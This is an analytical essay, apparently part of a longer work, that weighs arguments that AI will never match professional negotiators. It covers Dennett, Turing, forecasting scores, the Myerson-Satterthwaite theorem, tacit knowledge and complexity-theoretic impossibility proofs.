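The strongest reason to claim that AI will never do something is that doing it would involve a contradiction. No AI or person will ever reach a deal that gives both sides more than half of the total, because two shares can't add up to more than 100%. Mathematicians have likewise proved that nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge. In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), the philosopher Daniel Dennett observes that his colleagues tend to treat AI researchers like the people who keep trying anyway. But he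 points out that the philosophers' proofs, unlike the geometric one, rest on assumptions about what is plausible, and he compares them to the notorious proofs that bumblebees can't fly.

Anyone who says that physics rules out an AI negotiator has to explain how people can negotiate, since they are physical objects too. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues in *Can a machine be conscious?* that if "machine" means any physical system that works by cause and effect, living things are machines. The sceptic therefore needs to name something that brains have and no artefact could have. Dennett (1994) considers one candidate in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, which is that the brain's chemistry may be too fast and compact for any other material to match. He thinks this is conceivable but unlikely. Even if it were true, engineers would only have to use some organic material.

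Real limits on computing often don't prevent an AI from matching a human. A contract with 100 yes-or-no terms has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and a computer checking a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish. A human buyer who signs such a contract hasn't checked every version either, so an AI could match her without doing so.

A claim about present methods is easier to support, and often true. For example, a program that receives only text can't notice that a supplier looks nervous, but a developer might remove that limitation by adding a camera and training on video.

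Dennett's 1988 essay gives a larger example, the philosopher Hilary Putnam's doubt that anyone could write all of a sophisticated person's knowledge into a machine. Putnam thought it would take generations and produce something dreadfully unimaginative. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat was already attempting almost exactly this with CYC, a project to write out millions of facts by hand. CYC never became a general intelligence, so Putnam's doubts about the method look sound. But language models later picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone having to list the facts.

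"Nobody will ever want it or allow it" is a claim about adoption. Dennett argued in 1994 that nobody would build a conscious robot because it would probably always cost too much, just as nobody will ever make a gall bladder out of individual atoms, although a gall bladder is only an assembly of atoms. To support such a claim about negotiation, a sceptic would need the kind of evidence that explains why radiologists kept their jobs, such as who has to sign and who is liable for mistakes. The sceptic would also have to show that these arrangements will last, which is hard because laws and prices change. The claim is already false for small replenishment orders, which Walmart's system negotiates, but it is more plausible for peace treaties.

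The last meaning concerns what counts as the task. Turing (1950), which proposed judging machines by their conversation, quotes a speech in which the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". A sonnet could not meet that standard by its quality alone. Turing replies that we can't feel other people's thoughts either, and that we find out whether students understand a poem by questioning them. He imagines an examiner asking why Shakespeare's line has a summer's day and not a winter's day. He doubts that Jefferson would dismiss a machine as "an easy contrivance" if it kept answering such questions well.

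For some tasks, though, it does matter who does them. If a company has cheated a supplier and gets a program to apologise, the supplier may reasonably feel that nobody has apologised. Dennett accepts that origins can matter in law, as when only one estate may sell wine under its name, but he uses the term "origin chauvinism" for the belief that a perfect copy must be worse just because of where it came from. In most supply contracts the negotiator's origin doesn't matter, since a client who wants a low price and reliable delivery gets the same thing from either negotiator, human or AI. A sceptic can still insist that the AI didn't really negotiate, but no prediction about prices, deals or jobs follows from that.

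People sometimes change what they mean by the claim in the middle of an argument, for example from saying that something is impossible to saying that it isn't worth studying. At a debate at Tufts University in 1978, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked Roger Schank's programs for understanding ordinary language. As Dennett tells it, they began by condemning the whole approach as a conceptual error. By the end, Chomsky had conceded that the mind might be hundreds of makeshift devices working together, as Schank thought, but said this would be a shame because psychology would then not be "interesting".

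### From "I can't see how" to "it can't be done"

In Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a student called Chris says there are things a computer will never, ever be able to do, and supports this by asking whether a friend can imagine a computer writing a Proust novel. The friend may well be unable to, but that would show only the limits of the friend's imagination.

Dennett called this error "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity". *In The Beginning*, a web page that collects his uses of the phrase, includes a 1985 passage in which he admits making the mistake himself. The page also has a good example from chemistry. For 40 years, chemists assumed that the building blocks of RNA, a molecule that may have been central to the origin of life, first formed from three ready-made parts. For two of the four building blocks, nobody could find a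 way to join two of the parts, and scientists increasingly doubted that RNA could have formed on its own. But the failures were all on that one route, and in 2009 Powner, Gerland and Sutherland found another, in which both parts grew out of a common ingredient and didn't need to be joined.

In an October 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works mainly by letting people leave a building without looking foolish. He expects no equivalent signal for human-level AI, so he thinks experts will keep calling it distant until very late. They see it as distant largely because they don't know how to build it, and that feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939,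 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw the first one three years later.

Yudkowsky chose cases in which the doubters were wrong. He grants that people also said flight was decades away when it was, so not seeing how to do something is poor evidence of whether success is near or far. The evidence is even weaker for people outside the leading project, who don't know what its members have learned.

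He also describes a useful test. At a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. He got only two hesitant answers: a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. A few months later, an unexpected breakthrough brought programs closer to that score, but they didn't reach it. Someone who is sure that AI will never negotiate like a professional could try answering the same question. If they can't name a part of the job that AI will still fail at in 2028, they have little basis for saying what it will never do.

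The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke summed up this kind of history in his first law, which holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. The law is a half-serious rule of thumb, not a measured frequency, and it has exceptions. Distinguished scientists are right, for example, that perpetual motion is impossible. The law fits best when the scientist has no proof and is judging by the tools of the day. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how long it took before one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole field had once barely managed with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. An expert who spends months on a result knows better than anyone how hard it is now, but that knowledge is little help in predicting how hard it will be with later tools.

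### Judging every machine by the ones we have met

Turing calls one family of objections "arguments from various disabilities". People who make them accept that machines can do many things but insist that nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience and doing something really new.

People who claimed that a machine could never do some particular thing usually offered no support, so Turing guessed at the source of their belief. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide from a similarly small and local sample that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He thought many of the supposed limits came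 from how little machines could store. The complaint that a machine can't behave in very varied ways, for example, meant only that it couldn't have much storage, and until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare.

Descartes seems to have reasoned similarly in 1637, when he denied that a machine could ever reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. His reason, quoted in Madden's *Computers Are Probably Not Conscious, But Nobody Knows Why*, was that it is "for all practical purposes impossible" for a machine to have enough different organs to cope with every situation in life. The machines he knew were clockwork. Dennett suggests that Descartes could see the limits of ten thousand tiny gears, but that nobody at the time could have taken seriously the idea of a million gears spinning a million times a second.

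A modern example is someone who argues with a shop's chatbot about a refund and concludes that AI can't bargain. The customer's mistake is to generalize from one machine at one moment. Extrapolating from METR's time horizons is also induction, but it draws on how machines have changed from one generation to the next. Either conclusion would be wrong if later systems broke the pattern it relied on.

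### Certainty that no evidence can change

One of Turing's imagined critics claims that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answers that machines surprise him very often. He expects the critic to reply that any such surprise comes from a creative act in Turing's own mind and is no credit to the machine. If every surprise is explained this way, nothing a machine does could count against the claim.

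A probability of zero has the same effect. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person should assign to a hypothesis *H* after seeing evidence *E*:

*P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)*

Let *H* be the claim that AI can do the task. If *P(H)* is zero, the right-hand side is zero however strongly the evidence favours *H*. (If the person also gave *E* itself no chance of happening, the formula divides by zero and provides no answer.)

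Evidence can raise a very small probability but not a probability of zero. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at one in a million and then sees the results of two independent trials, each 1,000 times as likely if AI can do the task as if it can't. Each result multiplies the odds by 1,000, so the sceptic ends up at about even odds. The same results would not move a sceptic who started at zero, just as contrary results would not move an enthusiast who started at 100%.

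The Brier score penalizes this mistake fairly lightly because it can never exceed 1. The logarithmic score has no upper limit. It is *−ln p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both scores, and forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

| Chance given to AI succeeding | Brier score if it succeeds | Logarithmic score if it succeeds | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
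|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1 | Infinite | 0 |

Each time the stated chance falls by a factor of ten, the penalty for being wrong rises by another 2.3, and it grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Lowering a forecast from 1% to zero reduces the penalty by 0.01 if AI never succeeds. If AI does succeed, the forecaster's average penalty becomes infinite, and no number of good forecasts afterwards can bring it down. Even lowering the forecast from 1% to 0.1% reduces the expected penalty only if the real chance is below about 0.4%. Fermi's penalty for doubting uranium would have been 2.30, which is poor for one question but recoverable. Because he left a 10% chance that he was wrong, later experiments could still change his mind.

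### A denial with a proof behind it

Some claims that AI will never do something deserve near certainty, including one about bargaining. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller whose valuations are private. The result covers any set of rules, including free haggling, sealed bids, or a computer that collects a figure from each side and names a price.

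The theorem assumes that one object is for sale, neither side knows the other's value, the two values are independent, and either side might turn out to value the object more. It also assumes that both sides pursue their own interest, neither has to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider puts in money.

Suppose an object is worth $40 to its seller, who knows only that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. If she can name one final price *p*, her expected gain is *(p − 40) × (100 − p) ÷ 100*, which is highest at $70. But if the buyer's value is $60, he refuses that price, and they lose a trade that would have created a gain of $20.

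Better rules can remove the seller's reason to ask for too much, but only if someone subsidizes the trade. Suppose both sides report their values to a computer, which arranges a trade whenever the buyer's figure is higher. It charges the buyer the seller's figure and pays the seller the buyer's figure. Neither can gain by lying, because each person's report affects whether they trade but not the price they pay or receive. If the seller's true value is $40 and the buyer's is $60, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $60, so somebody else has to supply the missing $20.

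The same shortfall appears on average. In a scaled-up version of the set-up in the textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The possible gain from trade then averages $16.67 per pair, counting pairs that shouldn't trade as zero. The computer's scheme gives each side that much, so it pays out twice what the trade creates. Any other rules that complete every worthwhile trade have the same problem, because they must leave each side at least $16.67 on average, or somebody will have a reason to lie or stay away. In this example, the best rules that need no outside money complete only trades with a gain of at least $25. They lose 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the possible gain, because the lost trades are the ones with the smallest gains.

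The proof holds only under certain conditions. It doesn't apply if everyone knows that the seller's value is below $50 and the buyer's is above it, because a fixed price of $50 then works every time. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to people however rich they are and however the bargaining turns out. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that without this assumption, two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough or if their wealth affects their choices enough. Many negotiations also concern more than one thing, and Figueroa and Skreta's *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) studies this case with two assets.

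Under those conditions, it is safe to say that AI will never guarantee every worthwhile deal between strangers with secret values. The same is true of people, because the proof doesn't depend on whether the buyer and seller are humans, companies or programs. The theorem therefore can't show that human negotiators will keep an advantage. Turing made the same point to people who cited the limits that mathematical logic sets for computers, replying that nobody had proved the human mind to be free of them.

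Both people and programs could complete every worthwhile trade if they told the truth even against their own interest. AI might also change the conditions, perhaps by examining a seller's accounts so thoroughly that how much she values what she's selling is no longer secret. A trusted AI go-between that only asked each side for its price limit wouldn't help, since either side could lie to it.

A claim such as "AI will never sense that a supplier is about to walk away" might be true, but it has no stated conditions or derivation, so a critic has nothing to check. Dennett accepts that genuine proofs of impossibility exist, but says it is hard to tell them apart from failures of imagination. He writes that philosophers have traditionally tried to do this with more argument, while AI researchers prefer to build the thing and see whether it works.

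### What people usually mean by "never"

Most people who say that AI will "never" do something mean that it won't within any period that matters to their decisions. A 58-year-old purchasing director who says that AI will never do her job probably means that it won't before she retires at 65, since what happens in 2060 makes no difference to whether she should retrain. In that sense, she could be right even if AI takes over the work a year after she leaves.

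Someone with a different decision to make could misread the director's claim. Her 22-year-old trainee may be choosing a career that lasts more than 40 years. Suppose both want to be 95% sure that AI won't take over the work in the period that matters to them, and the chance is the same every year. The director can accept a chance of about 0.7% a year over seven years, while the trainee can accept only 0.13% a year over 40. The trainee therefore needs much stronger evidence than the director to make the same claim.

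To restate the claim that AI will never do something, the speaker chooses one meaning of "never", names a task and a standard, and adds a date and a probability.

| What someone says | A version that can be scored |
|---|---|
| AI will never replace me | There is a 5% chance that by the end of 2033 my employer will let AI conclude most of its supply negotiations without a person approving each one |
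| AI will never match a good negotiator | There is a 30% chance that AI will reach the professional level by the end of 2035 |
| No government will ever let AI make a treaty | There is a 1% chance that by the end of 2050 any member of the United Nations will let AI conclude a treaty without a person's approval |

Restating the claim can also help the speaker see which meaning they can defend. If the director means that AI won't bargain as well as a typical professional by the end of 2033, her 5% chance that it will is far below the mixture forecast's 65%. If she means that her employer won't hand over its negotiations by then, 5% is easier to defend, because adoption usually takes longer. Someone who means "ever" can give a probability that AI will never do the task, such as 20%, and then give dates for the other 80%.

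A denial also needs a date to turn out to be right. If people at the director's company are still approving most supply deals at the end of 2033, her 5% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.0025.

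## The main arguments that some professional work cannot be automated

The same few arguments that AI will never do a particular job come up in most professions. One of the oldest is that skilled people can't explain how they do their work.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. Polanyi had earlier worked out that cyclists stay upright at a given tilt by steering along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. They follow this rule without knowing it, and nobody learns to ride by studying it.

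Tacit knowledge seems to rule out automation if a programmer has to spell out every step for a computer, because skilled people can't spell out the steps they take. From the 1960s on, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the stronger claim that experts mostly see what a situation calls for rather than following rules, even hidden ones. Written rules also need further rules about when to apply them. "Concede slowly if the supplier is desperate" is useless to a program that can't recognise desperation, and any definition of desperation will have exceptions that need their own rules.

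Economists have based forecasts on the idea that tasks are hard to automate when people can't state the rules they follow. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules and assist them in other tasks, including persuading and selling. Autor later used the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the obstacle that unstated rules pose to automation.

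Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne tried to measure such obstacles in *The Future of Employment* (2013), which is famous for estimating that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then took nine ratings of every occupation from O*NET, a US government database, to represent things computers found hard, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and the 70 judgements, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be computerised. Jobs that depended heavily on dealing with people generally received low probabilities.

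The study used a model to extend what some experts believed in 2013 about 70 jobs to several hundred others, and did not test any computer at negotiating. O*NET defines negotiation as bringing people together and trying to reconcile their differences, which describes a mediator better than a buyer haggling over a price. When Frey and Osborne reappraised their work a decade later, they accepted that language models had weakened the obstacle to automating social tasks done online, but they expected work that depends on meeting people in person to remain hard to automate. The negotiation experiments with GPT-5 are consistent with their view of online tasks, but did not test their claim about in-person work.

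The weakest premise is that somebody has to state the rules. A developer who trains a model on examples never writes the rules down. The model makes a guess, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the next guess slightly better. After enough repetitions, the model has a skill that the developer can't explain either. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what AI implies about human learning, describes this kind of learning as central to modern AI. It also points out that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, and fail in ways that people don't. These differences could make AI slow to learn a skill or unreliable at it, but they don't mean that somebody has to state the rules.

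Some evidence from the job market suggests that AI can do tasks even when people can't state the rules they follow. Few translators could explain their rules for choosing one phrase over another, yet del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% on online freelance platforms. Autor himself wrote in 2024 that AI can acquire tacit knowledge, which earlier software could not.

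In 1992 Dreyfus accepted that neural networks don't need rules, but argued that a network would generalise from its examples as people do only if it had needs, desires and a body like theirs. Landgrebe and Smith go further in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They describe a practical intelligence that works below the level of consciousness, and claim that no relevant training data for it could ever exist.

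The argument that tacit knowledge puts negotiation beyond AI is hard to believe for negotiation by email, because the messages are all that the other side receives. Talks in person leave a much poorer record, but a trainee buyer learns by sitting in on meetings, trying things and seeing what happens, and a camera and microphone could capture most of what she sees and hears. AI can also learn from results without imitating anyone. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. A program can replay Go millions of times, which nobody can do with a real supply contract. Tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to expect AI to take longer to learn some parts of negotiation, but not to expect that it never will.

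### Feelings, reading them and being trusted

Negotiators themselves more often mention relationships. Pandey (2024), who manages software purchasing at the computer maker Dell, gives a careful version of their argument in *Why AI Can't Replace Human Skill in Deals*. He writes that negotiation centres on relationships and relationships on trust, which people build by acting with integrity, helping each other in hard times, keeping confidences and spending time together. AI can draft a friendly email, but he thinks it can't replace this contact. He also thinks negotiators have to listen closely and respond to emotions as they arise. The article is more cautious than its title. He says AI cannot replace this "at least right now", and he expects software to help people interpret tone of voice and body language in virtual meetings.

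Empathy in this sense combines three abilities, and a person can have some without the others. A good poker player can read an opponent's fear without feeling sympathy, and a con artist can win trust without deserving it. The abilities a negotiator needs depend on the result the client wants.

| Result | Having feelings | Reading feelings | Being trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower price on a routine order | Not needed | Helps a little | The buying company's record of paying is enough |
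| A trade between price and delivery time | Not needed | Helps | Helps, because each side has to reveal what it cares about |
| A supplier's real costs | Not needed | Helps | Essential |
| A sincere apology for a broken promise | Essential | Helps | Essential |

An experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak shows that reading people's feelings is different from being trusted. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), people described a difficult situation and received a reply. AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they were told that a reply came from an AI.

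At least one professional has changed their mind about part of the argument. In Vantage Partners' *Think AI Lacks The Humanity To Negotiate?*, a negotiation adviser recalls thinking that bots couldn't match human creativity and were best used for preparation. The adviser reconsidered after the MIT competition, in which warm agents did well. Positivity, gratitude and asking questions were all associated with better results there. The agents presumably didn't feel grateful, so warm behaviour can work without warm feelings, at least on other bots. The adviser also wants to know whether a bot can build a reputation over several negotiations, which would be closer to what Pandey means by a relationship.

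A better argument that having feelings matters comes from the economist Robert Frank, who argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions make threats and promises believable. Suppose the lowest price a supplier would rationally accept is $100,000, and a deal would create $50,000 in gains for the two sides to split. If the buyer offers $101,000, the supplier gets only $1,000 of those gains, but a purely rational supplier would still accept. If the buyer knows that this supplier gets furious at insulting offers and will walk out even at a loss, the buyer will start with a higher offer. A supplier that feels no anger seems to lose this advantage.

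However, the buyer avoids making a low offer because they expect the supplier to refuse it, and anger is only one reason to expect that. A company could instruct its software to reject any offer below a fixed share of the gain and let nobody override it during the talks. It would be hard to prove to the buyer that the instruction is real, but people have the same difficulty with anger, since they can fake it.

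Trust is the most serious obstacle of the three, because it depends on the other party. Customers in the 2019 experiment with sales calls bought far less once they knew they were talking to a machine. But much of the trust in business is in companies rather than individuals. A supplier ships goods before payment because the buyer's firm has always paid, and it will probably keep shipping if the firm changes the way it sends orders. Personal relationships also end when the buyer changes jobs, while an AI agent could keep the full history of favours and grievances for decades.

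Pandey's argument gives a reason to expect delay where people have to confide in a negotiator, and the delay could last as long as people feel uneasy about confiding in a machine. The argument is weak for repeat orders at known prices, where nobody has much to confide. To support the claim that AI will never take over negotiation, someone would have to show that the unease won't fade, even among people who grew up with AI.

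### Conversation as a system that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think mathematics rules out human-level AI. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) summed up the first edition of their book as "not by 2025, not ever!" The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the core argument.

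Landgrebe and Smith's *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) argues that no mathematical model can exist for the way people behave in dialogue. A computer program can only carry out a mathematical model, the argument goes, so no program can behave that way, and AGI is impossible because it would have to. The claim about dialogue is the part of the argument most relevant to negotiation.

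The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that no model can exist. Landgrebe and Smith defend this claim using the idea of an ergodic process, in which following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a process without this property from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. The crowd's average is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to any one player. After 20 rounds, players who started with $100 have $265 on average, but a player with ten wins and ten losses has $35.

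In machine learning, developers use a model's average error on known examples to estimate its error on future ones. The estimate is reliable only if the future examples come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of cases turn up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that don't repeat, so the cases a model handles in use will always differ from those in its training. For example, a model trained on ten years of supplier emails may have to deal with a kind of shortage that none of them mention, and its good record would not guarantee good results in that case.

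That is correct, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the model will fail. A human buyer's experience comes from the same ten years and doesn't give her a guarantee either. Rapaport (2023) makes this objection about self-driving cars in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. Landgrebe and Smith say that such cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, replies that people don't drive perfectly, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers do.

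Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, argues against the claim that people can cope with complex systems such as hurricanes and stock markets but computers can't. If coping means getting by with rough and often wrong approximations, computers can do it too, and computer models are among our best tools for dealing with hurricanes. If coping requires a full and accurate model, people can't do it either.

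Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to such processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. As strict materialists, they have to explain how a brain manages this without an accurate model when no machine could. They answer that the brain is itself a complex system, too complex to copy. Critics argue that a computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the simulation would have to start from the state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure.

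Landgrebe and Smith's argument about complexity is a good reply to people who want to copy a particular brain, but Simon points out that an AI developer doesn't need to do that. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can build a model that produces realistic hurricanes. Similarly, an AI negotiator can be competent without replicating a particular negotiator. Simon adds that complexity may not be special to brains, since training a neural network has several of the features Landgrebe and Smith list, including non-ergodic behaviour.

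Landgrebe and Smith's argument also doesn't show that AGI will never be possible. Rapaport notes that in their book they rule out every *known* type of mathematical model but don't prove that no other type could exist. At most, he says, they have shown that AGI is impossible in practice with present mathematics.

Landgrebe and Smith report OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of 138 problems it audited in a well-known programming benchmark were flawed, and that models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. But they accept that these flaws don't prove their thesis, because a bad test can't show that an ability is absent. They also predict that tests built from constantly renewed material will expose AI's limits, because AI can't cope with sequences of words that its training didn't contain. Taken literally, this prediction already looks wrong. Almost any sentence of 20 words is new, and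 the students who bargained with GPT-5 wrote thousands of messages that it can't have seen before. If the prediction is about situations that are new in some deeper way, someone needs to specify them before the next test.

The argument is about general intelligence. The 2019 paper leaves room for useful dialogue systems that fall far short of it, and Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines do not understand* (2023) compares what machines can achieve to a weather forecast, which reproduces the weather only in part. A sailor can use a forecast to decide whether to go out tomorrow even if it is wrong about next month. Negotiating a contract may likewise need only a partial model of how people talk, so even if AGI is impossible, the argument doesn't establish that AI will never do it.

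### A proof that learning human behaviour takes too long

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept much that Landgrebe and Smith deny. They assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. They claim to prove that nobody can find it by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

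They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with perfect data. She can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation *s* and a behaviour that a person might show in it. She may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, to look for a program *A* of limited size. The program doesn't have to be very human-like. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, she succeeds if

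*P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)*

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If five of 100 possible replies to an offer are human-like, the fraction is 5%. The margin *ε(n)* can be tiny, and it can shrink as the length *n* of the situations grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Her method doesn't have to work every time.

To show that this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that each pair a string of zeros and ones with a single digit, 0 or 1. The solver knows that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program predicts the digit perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The solver only has to say which. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, meaning that no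 method solves every case in a reasonable time as the strings get longer. (Like most results of this kind, it rests on an assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.)

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked. Anyone could give it the examples from the puzzle, let it produce a program and test that program on new examples. If the program beat guessing, a perfect one must exist, since the puzzle allows nothing in between. If the method still hadn't produced a program that beat guessing after several attempts, a perfect one almost certainly doesn't exist. Her method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara showed is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she does not have such a method and never will.

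Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the proof's mistake in the step that gives the puzzle's examples to the learning method. We assumed only that the method could learn from examples of human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including codes designed to be unbreakable. A method that learns well from human behaviour might learn nothing from these examples. In that case it wouldn't solve the puzzle, and there would be no contradiction. The proof actually shows that no method can learn every possible pattern, which researchers have known for decades.

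Guerzhoy shows the error by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The proof doesn't depend on any fact about people, so it would also show that no computer can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Computers have sorted ImageNet photographs well since 2012.

One of van Rooij's replies, according to Guerzhoy, is that the proof covers only patterns that a computer can generate quickly, not arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes far too little, since it still allows gibberish that no person would write. Human behaviour has a lot of structure; people who play chess, for instance, follow its rules. A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and would have to show that this behaviour is hard to learn. It would also have to account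 for how learning methods have built-in tendencies that can suit them to one kind of pattern. Children learn to talk from a few years of examples, so at least one kind of learner has tendencies that suit human conversation.

People have drawn the wrong conclusions about AI from similar theorems before. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a proof published in 1992 by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a neural network with just two hidden units and one output. They showed that deciding whether any setting of the network fits a given set of examples is intractable in the worst case. Developers have since been able to train networks with many billions of adjustable numbers because the cases they care about aren't the worst ones. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) finds the same contrast in automated mathematics, where proving theorems in a given logical system can look hopeless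 if the problems are chosen to be difficult, but much easier if they reuse familiar definitions and patterns of proof. Supply negotiations also reuse familiar patterns, such as a discount in return for a larger order.

van Rooij and colleagues know that their conclusion clashes with everyday experience of AI. They answer that today's systems are "decoys", which seem human-like only in undemanding tests and are wrong in exponentially many situations. Anyone who finds an AI very human-like, they write, isn't testing it critically enough. The theorem concerns what happens as situations grow ever longer, so no single chatbot could formally contradict it. But if every success counts as a sign of poor testing, no result could count against their reading of it either, which was Turing's complaint about critics who explained away every surprise.

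Their claim has also become stronger. The 2024 paper mainly argued against the claim that AGI is inevitable and close, and it called human-like AI astronomically unlikely within the next few decades or so. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's announcement of van Rooij and Guest's paper *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij says that AI can "never" be trained enough to reach human-level cognition. She cites the earlier research, which contains the gap that Guerzhoy found.

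Guerzhoy claims only that whether AI can learn to behave like people is an open question. The answer may not matter much for professional work. A client wants a negotiator to get good terms, and GPT-4o matched people's total gains in the chip-trading game while bargaining quite differently from them. A proof that AI can't imitate human buyers wouldn't rule out AI that buys well in a different way.

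### A ceiling on skill

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI will change the economy over decades, make a more modest claim in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect AI to beat people by a wide margin in some fields, as it has in chess, but think that in others trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

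The Brier score shows how such a limit can arise in forecasting. Suppose that each of many events has an 80% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 80% every time and scores 0.16 on average, because a fifth of the events don't happen. Someone who says 70% scores 0.17. An AI can improve on that person by only 0.01, however intelligent it is, because the remaining 0.16 is due to chance.

Nobody knows how close real forecasters are to this limit. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, while the best language model scored 0.101 (lower is better). It extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters around late 2026. That wouldn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because matching superforecasters isn't outperforming them. Their prediction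 will look doubtful if AI's scores keep falling to well below 0.081 in the following years.

The prediction about persuasion has held up less well. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers did, so the canvassers can't have been close to the limit of what persuasion can do. The study doesn't strictly disprove the prediction yet, because giving to a charity costs money but isn't clearly against the giver's interests. A better test would have AI and trained people try to talk someone into a plainly bad deal, such as paying more than the market price, though researchers would need an ethical way to run it.

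The value two parties can create together in a negotiation is limited. Pairs of students reached 87.4% of the maximum in the job exercise, so even a perfect negotiator could create only about 14% more than they did. One negotiator's share of that value could grow much more, in principle from half to nearly all. AI might increase its share by persuading better or by working out the worst deal the other side would accept.

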